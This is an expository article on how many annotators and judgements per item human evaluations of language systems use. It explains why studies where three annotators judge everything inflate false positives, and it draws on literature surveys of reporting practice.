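# Annotator Numbers in Human Evaluation of Language Systems: How Many Annotators, How Many Judgements per Item, and What a Study's Design Can Show

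## Annotators, items and judgements, and the ways to arrange them

Human evaluation is the practice of asking people to judge what a language system has produced, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply. Researchers do it because automatic scores miss a good deal of what readers notice. Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2023), in *How to do human evaluation*, give an example using BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "The boy walked his dog yesterday", the two-word form of BLEU gives the same score to a version in which the boy walked his pet and one in which he ate his dog, though any reader can tell them apart. Language models now do part of the judging, but researchers still need human judgements to find out how well the model judges perform, as Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions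 of the Gold Standard*.

People cost money and disagree with each other, so anyone planning an evaluation has to decide how many people to ask and who judges what. An annotator is a person who judges system outputs (papers also use rater, evaluator or participant). An item is a thing to judge, such as a summary or a conversation, and a judgement is one annotator's rating, ranking or label of one item. Judgements per item, written K, is the number of different annotators who judge the same item. The annotator count, written A, is the number of different people who judged anything in the study. Allocation is the rule for which items, and how many, each annotator judges. K and A are easy to confuse, and most of the problems in this subject come from papers that report K but not A.

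The number of judgements an item needs depends on the study's purpose. Most evaluations in research papers compare systems by averaging each system's scores over many items. One odd judgement has little effect on that average, so a few judgements per item can be enough. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), this is why Direct Assessment, a protocol for rating machine translation, collects only roughly one to two judgements per translated segment.

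A study that has to score single items cannot rely on an average over many items. If a hospital wants to know whether a particular answer is medically correct, its only evidence is the few judgements of that answer. People who build labelled datasets face the same limit. They commonly collect three to five judgements per item and merge them into one label before releasing the data, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

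Merging judgements makes sense if disagreement is error. But for questions such as whether a reply is offensive, the disagreement itself may be worth measuring, and then K has to be much larger. Suppose 30% of people would call a reply unsafe. An estimate of that share from five randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which makes it close to useless. With 123 annotators, the standard error is about 4 points. The figure of 123 comes from DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that Pandita and colleagues use, in which all 123 annotators judged every conversation.

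### Crossed, nested and block designs

In the tables below, each row is an annotator and each column is a document. A dot means that the annotator judged every system's output for that document.

In a fully crossed design, every annotator judges everything. With three annotators and six documents, K is 3 and A is also 3.

| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
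| Annotator 1 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Annotator 2 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Annotator 3 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, ran a fully crossed study. Eight language models each produced emojis to sum up the feeling of each of 290 Bangla sentences, and three fluent speakers rated every result from 1 to 5, for 6,960 judgements in all. Because all three rated the same results, the researchers could separate differences between annotators from differences between sentences. But each annotator had to give 2,320 ratings, and this workload is why fully crossed studies tend to have few annotators.

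In a nested design, each annotator has a private set of documents and K is 1.

| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | ● | ● | | | | |
| Annotator 2 | | | ● | ● | | |
| Annotator 3 | | | | | ● | ● |

Researchers cannot calculate agreement from such data because no item has two judgements. If Annotator 2's scores are low, they also cannot tell whether Annotator 2 is harsh or documents 3 and 4 were hard to summarize. They can still compare the systems, because Annotator 2 judged all of them on those two documents.

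A block design sits between the two. The researcher splits the documents into batches and gives each batch to its own small group.

| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Annotator 2 | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Annotator 3 | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Annotator 4 | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Annotator 5 | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Annotator 6 | | | | ● | ● | ● |

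This table has the same number of dots as the fully crossed one, and the same K, but twice as many people did the work and each did half as much. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used a larger version of this design to compare four summarization systems and human-written reference summaries. They split 100 documents into 20 blocks of five and assigned three annotators to each block. Nobody worked on more than one block, so each rating task used 60 people. Blocks can also be larger, as in the Stanford toxicity dataset, another of the sources that Pandita and colleagues draw on. Its 17,280 annotators judged 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20.

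Many crowdsourced studies follow none of these plans exactly, and usually nobody chose the allocation they end up with. The platform gives items to whoever turns up, some people judge two items and others fifty, and the dots in the resulting table form no regular pattern.

### Three annotators or three hundred

Suppose a researcher reports a comparison of summarization systems with "100 documents, 3 judgements per summary". Steen and Markert point out that this could describe a study in which 3 annotators judged every summary, or one in which 300 annotators each judged the summaries of a single document. It could also describe their own block design, with 60 annotators. All of these studies have 300 judgements of each system, and a reader cannot tell from the description which one took place.

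Two studies can use the same number of questions and judgements per item but very different numbers of annotators. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) took 100 patient questions and had three physicians judge each answer. The team hired six physicians and divided them into two groups of three, with 50 questions per group, so each physician judged 150 answers. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also started from 100 questions and collected three judgements per item, but used 428 annotators. An item in that study was a pair of interfaces shown side by side. Both papers report the number of annotators, but 58 of the 95 summarization studies that Steen and Markert surveyed do not.

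It matters who supplied the 300 judgements because an annotator's lasting preferences can favour one system. For example, one annotator may prefer short summaries, and one of the systems may write them. If that person is one of three annotators who judge every document, their preference affects a third of the judgements on each. Adding documents does not help, because the same preference affects each new one. If the person is one of 300 annotators who each judge a single document, their preference affects only one of the 300 judgements, and the other annotators' preferences differ and largely average out.

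### The standard error of a comparison

The size of this effect has a simple formula. It holds for a balanced study, meaning one in which all annotators do equal amounts of work and all documents get equally many judgements, and in which each annotator judges both systems on every document assigned to them. With A annotators, D documents and J judgements per system, the variance of the difference between two systems' average scores is

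2 × (system-by-annotator variance / A + system-by-document variance / D + residual variance / J)

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured gap between two systems typically falls from the gap that unlimited annotators and documents would give. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive the equivalent expression for psychology experiments, where participants correspond to annotators and targets to documents. Their variances are on a different scale because they code the two conditions as +1 and −1.

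System-by-annotator variance measures how much people differ in which system they prefer. Each annotator has one set of preferences however many documents they judge, so only adding annotators averages those preferences out, and the formula divides this variance by A. System-by-document variance measures how much a system's relative quality changes from one document to the next. For example, one summarizer may do well on sports reports and badly on court cases. Covering more documents averages this out. The residual is everything left over, including slips of attention and one annotator's peculiar reaction to one summary. Every new judgement helps average it out, so the formula divides it by J. The factor of 2 is there because the difference between the two systems' averages includes the noise in both.

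The formula has no term for severity, although annotators often differ greatly in how severe they are. If an annotator marks everything one point lower than others would, the averages for systems X and Y fall by the same amount, and the effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. A document that is hard for every system drops out in the same way. Judd and colleagues make the general point that differences in participants' average responses do not enter the standard error when every participant responds in both conditions.

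The cancellation depends on each annotator judging both systems. Schuff and colleagues call this a within-subject design; in a between-subject design, each person sees only one system. In the emoji study, the three annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst of the eight systems were 0.34 points apart. If the most severe annotator had rated one system and the most generous another, their difference in severity would have shifted the comparison by about 1.5 points.

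The table applies the formula to the 100-document study, with D = 100 and J = 300 throughout. The variances are invented for the example: 0.05 for system-by-annotator, 0.25 for system-by-document and 1 for the residual. The middle columns show the terms inside the brackets, before doubling.

| Annotators | Annotator term | Document term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0167 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.21 |
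| 60 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.11 |

The variance between annotators is the smallest of the three, but with only three annotators it contributes about three quarters of the uncertainty, because it is divided by 3 while the others are divided by 100 and 300. Going from 3 annotators to 60 nearly halves the standard error. Going from 60 to 300 hardly changes it, because by then most of the remaining error comes from the limited number of documents and judgements. This study therefore doesn't need 300 annotators, but 3 is far too few if people's preferences vary this much.

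With three annotators, the standard error cannot fall below 0.18 however many documents the study uses, and that is still higher than with 60 annotators and 100 documents. If annotators did not differ at all in which system they preferred, the annotator term would be zero and all three studies would have a standard error of 0.11. An analyst who ignores the annotator term will report 0.11 even when annotators do differ, which leads to false positives.

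The number of annotators can be misleading when some do much more work than others. Suppose that 60 people took part, but one judged all 100 documents and the other 59 shared the remaining 200 judgements of each system. That one person's preferences then have a weight of one third. The annotator term is about as large as it would be with 8 annotators who did equal amounts of work, and the standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.15. Steen and Markert also note that a study's ability to detect differences depends on how evenly the work is divided as well as on the number of annotators.

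The invented system-by-annotator variance of 0.05 is slightly lower than the figure of about 0.07 implied by the analysis of variance in the emoji study, which used a five-point scale. With three annotators, a variance of 0.07 alone gives the gap between any two systems a standard error of about 0.21, against a total spread of 0.34 from first place to last. The study's unstable rankings are consistent with an error that large. When Sadab and Sakhawat removed one annotator at a time, the top system changed in two cases out of three, and one model ranked first with one pair of annotators and last with another. They calculated that a dependable ranking would take 27 annotators on the same 290 sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. The 27 may well be too low, since the calculation seems to treat the observed spread between systems as real, and by their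 own test that spread is indistinguishable from annotator noise. It is also an estimate from only three people, on a task where opinions vary widely, so it should not serve as a rule for summaries or translations.

A study can legitimately drop the annotator term by making a smaller claim. If a publisher has three editors and wants to know which system those three prefer, they are the whole population of interest and their tastes are part of the answer. A researcher who writes that system X is better than system Y, without saying for whom, is treating the annotators as a sample of people in general. The standard tool for that case is a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats annotators and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies.

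### Errors, agreement, reliability and validity

The false positive rate of a test, also called its type I error rate, is how often it finds a difference when none exists. Researchers usually set it at 5%, though the actual rate can be far higher if the analysis is wrong for the design. Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that does exist, and Schuff and colleagues give 80% as the usual minimum. In the invented example, if the true gap between two systems were 0.3 points, power would be about 78% with 300 annotators, 74% with 60 and 29% with 3. Even 29% is too high, because the calculation treats the variation among annotators as known, and three people give a very poor estimate of it.

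Inter-annotator agreement is how far annotators give the same judgement to the same item, usually with a correction for chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Given how often each person used the two labels, they would be expected to agree on 54 by chance, so they achieved 16 of the 46 possible agreements beyond chance, a score of 0.35. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If both annotators call 95% of utterances statements, chance agreement is 90.5%, so observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

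Papers tend to report agreement as evidence of quality, but agreement concerns single items. Reliability is the broader question of whether a repeat of the study, with new annotators and new items, would reach the same result, and the answer can differ from one result to another. In Steen and Markert's experiments, annotators agreed rather poorly about individual summaries, yet separate halves of the data gave the systems much the same average scores. Low agreement would be a serious problem for someone who needed the score of one summary, but it was tolerable for ranking five sets of summaries with 60 annotators.

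A study is valid if it supports the claim the researcher draws from it. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition, since annotators who contradict one another cannot all be right, but they warn that agreement does not guarantee validity. Annotators may agree because they share a prejudice. An untested questionnaire about "trust" or "quality" may also measure something other than what the researcher intended.

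The emoji ratings were meant to measure how well each system captured the feeling of a sentence, but they most closely tracked how many emojis the system printed. The average number per sentence accounted for 78.7% of the variance between systems' scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only pairs of outputs with the same number of emojis for the same sentence, which left 2,599 pairs, the ranking changed, and Gemini-2.0-Flash moved from sixth place to first. The three annotators differed in how much they favoured longer strings of emojis. One annotator's ratings rose by about a third of a point per extra emoji, another's rose by less than a tenth, and the third's showed no clear trend. A larger sample of annotators would have shown how common this preference is, but if most people share it, the study would only have produced a more reliable ranking by length.

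The choice of annotators also limits who a result applies to. The three annotators in that study were all university-educated and of similar age. Judd and colleagues note that recruiting similar people reduces the variance and so raises power, but the result then applies only to people like those recruited.

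## What papers leave out about their annotators

These calculations all require the annotator count, which most readers can find only in the published paper. Two research groups have read large sets of papers to see how often they include it. One group covered summarization papers from 2017 to 2019, and the other covered more recent papers on many kinds of long text.

### Summarization papers, 2017 to 2019

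Steen and Markert surveyed the summarization papers from five conferences and two journals in computational linguistics and kept the 105 that presented a new system for summarizing whole documents. Of these, 47 had no new human evaluation. The other 58 contained 95 human evaluation studies.

| Detail | Studies that omit it, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | 1 |
| Judgements per summary | 28 |
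| Annotator count | 58 |
| Enough information to work out the full design | 69 |

The last row counts a study if a reader could work out from the paper who judged what, even if the paper didn't spell it out. Only 26 studies met this fairly generous standard. Since 37 studies gave an annotator count, at least 11 of those left the allocation unclear.

Only 6 of the 49 crowdsourced studies, which recruited annotators through an online platform, described their design in full, compared with 20 of the other 46 studies. This is probably because a researcher who crowdsources has to work out the numbers from the platform's records, while one who asks three colleagues to judge everything can describe the design in a sentence.

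Almost all of the 26 fully described studies had a few people judge every item, and 25 of the 37 studies with a known annotator count used five or fewer. The 69 studies without a full description may have been different, since 43 of them used crowdsourcing, which can involve anywhere from a handful of people to several hundred. The typical annotator count in these papers is therefore unknown.

### Long-form generation papers, 2024 and 2025

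Mei and colleagues, whose survey appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, searched more widely. They started from 9,172 conference papers and used keywords and language models to find those in which people judged long free-form text, such as dialogues, summaries and stories. This left 1,891 papers. From these they drew 356 from conferences in 2024 and 2025, more than a third of them from ACL 2024. Five people read the 356 papers and removed 72 that did not belong, leaving 284.

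The readers checked each paper against 20 yes-or-no criteria:

- Four concern the task: which qualities the annotators judged, why the researchers chose those qualities, whether they cited earlier work in support, and what instructions they gave.
- Nine concern the annotation: the annotator count, the number of items, any power analysis, the recruitment platform, restrictions on who could take part, pay, ethics review, quality procedures and the interface.
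- Seven concern the analysis: the annotators' background, an agreement score, the number of items behind that score, how the researchers settled disagreements, whether they discarded any data, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and limitations.

Not every criterion applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to meet 15 or 16. The median paper met 7, and only five papers met more than 13.

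The number of annotators was one of the better-reported details. It appeared in 77% of papers, and the number of items appeared in 85%. Among papers that gave an annotator count, the median was three. The median number of items was 170, and the range was 10 to 23,040. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and fewer than one in ten gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval.

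These rates probably make reporting look better than it is, because the coding was deliberately lenient. A paper got credit for any information about a criterion, even if it was too little to be useful. The readers also looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper, so a paper could omit the count from its second study without losing credit.

With 284 papers, the sampling error on the 77% is only about 2.5 percentage points. Coding mistakes are harder to assess. In a test on five papers, the three assistant readers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, but the test left out open-ended questions. One of the lead researchers also rechecked 105 of the other readers' papers.

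For the papers that nobody read in full, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the same questions. They compared its answers with the human ones on 125 papers and reported results only for questions where it was right more than 75% of the time. It did well on whether a paper gave a measure of statistical uncertainty (94%) but no better than chance on whether it included the annotators' instructions (50%). This check covered only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The model also had to extract the annotator count, but its accuracy on that task is unpublished, so the 77% is based only on the human readers' answers.

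The survey gives less information about judgements per item and how items were allocated. Its full codebook has 37 questions, and one of the 17 outside the core criteria covers how many annotators judged each item, but Mei and colleagues do not say how many papers gave this number. No question covers how the researchers divided the items among annotators. The closest concerns the number of items behind the agreement score. A paper could get credit on that question by giving the number or by stating that all annotators judged all items, and only 17% of papers did so. The survey therefore cannot show how many of the papers with an annotator count also described their design.

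Some of the counts may not include everyone who took part. The codebook question is just "Number of annotators", and a paper that mentions "three annotators" may mean three in total or three per item. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) had this problem in *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* when they tabulated 23 papers from 2020 on generating poems, jokes, stories and similar text. For nine of the papers, they could list the number of annotators only per item, such as a headline or lyric. Only one paper made clear how many outputs a single annotator could judge.

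### Why the two surveys do not show a trend

The annotator count was missing from 61% of the summarization studies and from 23% of the more recent papers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) shows why this difference is not enough to conclude that reporting improved. The survey examined rating-scale evaluations from a single conference, EMNLP 2019, which falls within the period that Steen and Markert covered.

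| Survey | Papers | Annotator count missing | Judgements per item missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert | Summarization, 2017–2019 | 61% of studies | 29% of studies |
| Card and colleagues | Various tasks, 2019 | 28% of experiments | 34% of experiments |
| Mei and colleagues | Long-form generation, 2024–2025 | 23% of papers | No figure |

The two older surveys differ by nearly as much as the oldest and newest papers do. The choice of papers and the coding rules can evidently change the figure by 30 points, independently of any change over time.

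The two surveys' figures might differ for several reasons. Steen and Markert counted every study, while Mei and colleagues counted each paper once. About half of the summarization studies used crowdsourcing, where full descriptions were rare. If researchers have since turned to small in-house teams, papers would report the number of annotators more often even if nobody had become more careful. A lenient coder may also accept "three annotators" where a strict one would ask whether that was the total. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a change because it used one coding scheme throughout. It found the number of annotators reported for 50% of annotation tasks from 2018–2021 and 68% from 2022–2025.

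### What a reader cannot work out

When a paper gives the number of items and the judgements per item but not the number of annotators, a reader can only work out a range for it. With D items and K judgements of each, there must be at least K annotators, and there can be at most D × K, if nobody judges more than one item. The more items there are, the wider this range is. For 170 documents with three judgements each, there could be anywhere from 3 to 510 annotators.

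A limit on each person's workload would narrow the range. In the one paper where Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found such a limit, an annotator could rate at most 30 of 250 images. If each image needed three ratings, that rule alone would guarantee at least 25 annotators. (The paper also gave the actual number, which was 154.)

The range matters because the standard error depends on the number of annotators. With the variances invented for the earlier example, a comparison of two systems on 170 documents would have a standard error of 0.20 points with 3 annotators and 0.08 with 510. If system X beat system Y by 0.3 points, its lead would be one and a half standard errors with 3 annotators, which could easily be chance. With 510 annotators it would be more than three and a half, which is strong evidence. If the paper doesn't report the number of annotators, readers can't tell which case applies.

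Besides the number of annotators, this calculation requires knowing how much they differ. Card and colleagues note that papers rarely report this either, but a reader can borrow an estimate from similar studies, as Card and colleagues did. They obtained the raw ratings behind six datasets, estimated how much annotators and items varied, and simulated new experiments with the same amount of variation. At the level of variation typical of most of these datasets, a study with 3 annotators and 100 items had too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the simulations, they also had to specify which annotators judged which items. They assumed that every annotator judged every item, and acknowledged that real studies do not always work this way.

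When a paper leaves out a count, readers also cannot check its significance tests. Of the 95 summarization studies, 34 used a t-test or an analysis of variance, standard tests for differences between averages that assume independent observations. That assumption holds if each annotator judges a single document and the researchers average the judgements of each document before testing. It fails if the same three people judge every document, and in Steen and Markert's simulations the false positive rate rose to as much as eight times its intended level. A reader who sees "p < 0.05" without a description of the design cannot tell whether the assumption holds. Another 47 studies reported no test or confidence interval, and their readers lack the numbers to calculate one.

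Readers also need both the number of annotators and some description of them to judge to whom the result applies. Three people are a very small sample of readers, however many summaries they judge, but 300 might represent a population reasonably well if the researchers recruited them sensibly. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 29% of papers gave no information about the annotators' background and 65% did not name a recruitment platform.

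### When a report can do without the count

An agreement score cannot make up for a missing annotator count. Fleiss' kappa, a common score for three or more annotators, depends only on how many annotators chose each label for each item, not on who they were. The same set of labels therefore gives the same kappa whether 3 people produced it or 3,000. Krippendorff's alpha, another common score, also does not depend on who the annotators were.

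Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an example from Haber and colleagues as a model of thorough reporting. In that study, three annotators labelled each of 15,000 online comments as an attack or not. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.314. From those figures alone, the number of annotators could be anywhere between 3 and 45,000. Haber and colleagues also state that there were 14 annotators, so each labelled about 3,200 comments on average. One person with an unusual idea of what counts as an attack could therefore have affected thousands of labels, and readers couldn't tell this from the kappa.

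When a paper doesn't state how many annotators took part, readers can sometimes infer the number from Cohen's kappa, which compares two particular annotators. If the paper gives a single Cohen's kappa for the whole set of items, the reader can infer that two people did the work. This inference fails if the two overlapped on only some of the items, since other people may have judged the rest.

Agreement on single items doesn't show how reliably a study compares systems. In Steen and Markert's study, annotators rating coherence had an alpha of only 0.22, but the system scores from separate halves of the data correlated at 0.96.

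Releasing the data is a much better solution, provided the release identifies which annotator made each judgement. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail. The most common is a single merged label per item, while some datasets give the share of annotators who chose each label. Neither shows how many annotators took part. Other datasets give every individual label with an anonymous code for the annotator, and a few add information such as age or political affiliation. With either of these, anyone can count the annotators, see how the items were allocated among them and fit a mixed-effects model.

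Three datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed show how much the codes add. The averages below follow from the totals they report.

| Dataset | Items | Judgements per item | Annotators | Judgements per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 3.1 | 18 | 4,807 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 3.6 | 82 | 2,576 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 4.2 | 1,481 | 40 |

The two projects are similar in their numbers of items and judgements per item, but the average annotator in the hate speech dataset did 120 times as much work as the average annotator in the sentiment dataset. The codes also let Prabhakaran and colleagues compare each person's labels with the majority vote, which would have been impossible with only the merged labels. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators agreed with the majority at most slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa below 0.3).

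Released data must identify each annotator by the same code throughout, because a file that restarts the numbering with every batch would make a few annotators look like many. The data also have to stay available, since some authors do not reply to requests years later and others no longer have the information. The paper should still report the number, because few readers will download a file and fit a model to find out something the authors could have stated in a sentence.

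The researchers' remaining defence is that they only meant to describe the annotators they used. This can be legitimate, as with the publisher and its three editors. In that case, a simple test on the document averages is sound if all three editors judged every document.

Even with this defence, authors still need to describe the design, because differences in severity cancel only if each editor rated both systems. They must also state the narrower claim in the paper, not retreat to "our annotators preferred it" only when a critic asks how many there were. A narrower claim also makes it matter more who the annotators were. A preference among a system's own developers is of little interest to anyone else, and of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that gave any background information, 13% used their own authors as annotators.

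## Three annotators who judge everything: false positives in a summarization study

The case against using only three annotators has so far relied on invented variances. Steen and Markert instead estimated how much real people differ in taste, using judgements from 60 people. They then simulated the results standard tests would give if three people with the same spread of tastes judged everything.

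### The experiment

The study used 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles with five summaries of each. One was the reference summary that came with the article, and the other four came from systems published between 2017 and 2020. Those systems are long obsolete and matter here only because readers liked their summaries to different degrees.

Three annotators judged all 25 summaries in each block of five articles, in random order. The annotators were native English speakers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Steen and Markert ran the study four times, asking about either coherence or repetition and collecting either ratings from 1 to 7 or a ranking of each article's five summaries. Every version had 60 annotators and produced 1,500 judgements. Steen and Markert did not ask about content, because annotators would have had to read the articles, or about fluency, because most of the systems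 were already too fluent to tell apart.

| Summaries | Average coherence rating | Average repetition rating (7 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.25 | 5.85 |
| Pointer-generator | 4.81 | 5.63 |
| Reference | 4.33 | 6.14 |
| Sentence rewriter | 4.17 | 4.88 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 5.16 |

Two of the systems beat the reference summaries on coherence, probably because the references in this corpus are lists of highlights rather than connected prose. Seneca came last, although its developers designed it to write coherently.

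### Low agreement and stable averages

| Version | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much people disagree about the same summary with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled the ratings among all the summaries. It is 1 when there is no disagreement and about 0 when the ratings might as well have been shuffled. Krippendorff advised treating data with an alpha below 0.8 as unreliable, and all four versions are far below that.

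Steen and Markert calculated split-half reliability, which imitates running the study twice. They randomly divided the data into two halves with no annotators or documents in common, averaged each system's scores within each half, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. They did this for 1,000 random divisions and averaged the correlations.

The two measures can differ this much because averaging removes most of the error in single ratings. Suppose a typical rating is 1.5 points away from what the average reader would give. One rating can't separate a summary that deserves a 5 from one that deserves a 4. But each half of the study contains 150 ratings of each system. If their errors were independent, the average would be off by only about 0.12 points, far less than the 1.7 points between the best and worst systems on coherence. The errors are not quite independent,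 since each annotator judged five documents, but with 30 annotators in each half, their preferences largely average out.

Differences in severity also lower alpha without affecting the comparison of systems. A harsh annotator disagrees with a generous one about every summary, even if both put the systems in the same order. Rankings remove these differences, which is probably part of why annotators agreed more on coherence when they ranked summaries than when they rated them. They agreed less on repetition when they ranked. Most of the repetition ratings were 7, meaning no repetition, so annotators who had to rank the summaries without ties often chose an order arbitrarily, and some complained about this.

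A split-half reliability of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only five sets of summaries, the correlation depends heavily on the highest- and lowest-scoring sets. BART and Seneca were so far apart on coherence that the systems between them could change places without reducing the correlation much. The repetition ratings reached 0.95 even though Steen and Markert could not separate several neighbouring systems in their analysis.

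The high values also depend on having 30 different annotators in each half. A study in which three people judge everything cannot be split this way. If its researchers divide only the documents, the same three people's preferences will affect both halves and make the averages match. The correlation may then be very high even if three other people would have ranked the systems differently.

### Why one person's judgements are not independent

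Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, introduce the problem with an example about cat food. A manufacturer compares two recipes for 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening, and weighs how much the cat eats. Only seven cats take part, one for each day of the week. The 56 meals seem to give some evidence that recipe 2 is better, but the evidence about cats in general is much weaker than the number of meals suggests, because a cat that happens to like recipe 2 will have eaten more of it on all four of its days.

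Suppose that summarization systems X and Y are equally good for readers in general, but one annotator likes X's style and tends to rate its summaries 0.3 points higher, whatever the document. Anyone who has seen the first ten differences between this annotator's ratings of X and Y can guess the direction of the eleventh. Judgements are independent only if, once the systems' true averages are known, earlier judgements don't help predict later ones.

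The paired t-test assumes that the difference in score between X and Y on one document is independent of the difference on any other. It divides the average difference by a standard error calculated from the scatter of the differences. If the same three people judge every document and on average prefer X by 0.2 points, their preference adds 0.2 to every difference, which raises the average but doesn't change the scatter. The data then look the same as they would if X were 0.2 points better for everyone.

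Some researchers use the approximate randomization test instead, because it doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution. A computer swaps the two systems' scores within a random selection of pairs, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled datasets with a difference at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that, if the systems are equal, each pair of scores was just as likely to come out the other way round, regardless of the other pairs. An annotator who prefers X violates this assumption, because the preference favors X in every pair. Random swapping cancels out the preference, so the shuffled differences are small and the real one looks extreme.

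### A model that includes the annotators

Steen and Markert analysed their ratings with a mixed-effects ordered logit model. "Ordered" means that the model treats the ratings from 1 to 7 as ordered categories, without assuming that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Each summary has a position on a hidden scale of quality, and six thresholds divide that scale into the seven ratings. For each rating c,

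logit P(rating ≤ c) = threshold for c − (system effect + annotator effects + document effects)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Suppose the threshold between 4 and 5 is at 0 and a summary's position is 1. The probability of a rating of 4 or lower is 27%. If the annotator is harsh enough to lower the position by 1, the probability rises to 50%. If this annotator also favors the system enough to raise the position by 0.5, the probability falls to 38%.

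A random intercept represents an annotator's severity, which applies to every summary they read. Random slopes represent how much more or less they favour each system. Documents also have random intercepts and slopes, since some articles are hard to summarize well and some suit one system better than another. The model assumes that annotators' tastes follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates the width of that distribution, rather than treating any one annotator's tastes as facts about readers in general. The variance of the annotators' slopes corresponds to the system-by-annotator variance in the formula for the standard error.

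### What happens when all systems are equal

Steen and Markert also used the fitted model to generate artificial ratings. They set all the system effects to zero, so no system was better than another for readers in general, but kept the variation among annotators and documents. Any difference a test found between systems was therefore a false positive. They simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, varied the number of annotators from 3 to 300, and ran 2,000 trials of each design.

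With three annotators, tests at the 0.05 level falsely found a difference in about 40% of trials, for both coherence and repetition. The t-test and the randomization test both had this problem. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high, well beyond the random error expected from 2,000 trials. The rate fell to the intended 5% only when 300 people each judged a single document and the researchers averaged the three judgements of each document before testing.

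Working through the variance formula by hand gives the same order of magnitude. The invented variances were 0.05 for system-by-annotator, 0.25 for system-by-document and 1 for the residual. An analyst who runs a t-test on all 300 pairs of ratings as if they were independent in effect adds these variances, doubles the sum and divides by 300. The square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.093. The true standard error with three annotators is 0.21, mainly because the analyst should have divided the system-by-annotator variance by 3, not 300.

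The test reports a difference when the gap between the systems is more than 1.96 times the supposed standard error, which is 0.18 points. But 0.18 is only 0.86 of the true standard error, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large 39% of the time. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Annotators | True standard error | False positives, testing 300 separate judgements | False positives, testing 100 document averages |
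|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 39% | 32% |
| 60 | 0.12 | 11% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.11 | 10% | 5% |

Averaging by document accounts for the relation between the three judgements of each document, but not for the same three people judging every document. The false positive rate with three annotators therefore remains above 30%.

The close match with the simulation is partly luck, since the variances are invented. The 39% would fall to 18% if the system-by-annotator variance were 0.01, and rise to 51% if it were 0.1. But even 18% is more than three times the rate the researcher intended.

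Adding documents makes the problem worse. With three annotators and 1,000 documents, the supposed standard error shrinks to 0.03 while the true one is still 0.19, and the false positive rate rises to 76%. A researcher who responds to an uncertain result by having the same three people judge more summaries will therefore probably find a significant difference even if none exists.

### The same error in real data

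Unlike a simulation, a real study has no known right answer, so it can only show how much a conclusion depends on the analysis. That dependence can be large. The three-annotator emoji study compared eight language models, which make 28 pairs. Sadab and Sakhawat found 19 significant differences with a paired test across sentences, and 13 after correcting for the number of comparisons, but none when they treated the annotators as a sample.

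An analysis of variance divides the variation between systems by a measure of noise, and chance would produce a ratio near 1. Here, the variation between systems was 11.85. Dividing it by the residual noise, 0.64, gives a ratio of 18.6 and a tiny p-value. Dividing it instead by the measure of how much the annotators disagreed about the systems, 20.25, gives a ratio of 0.59 and a p-value of 0.76.

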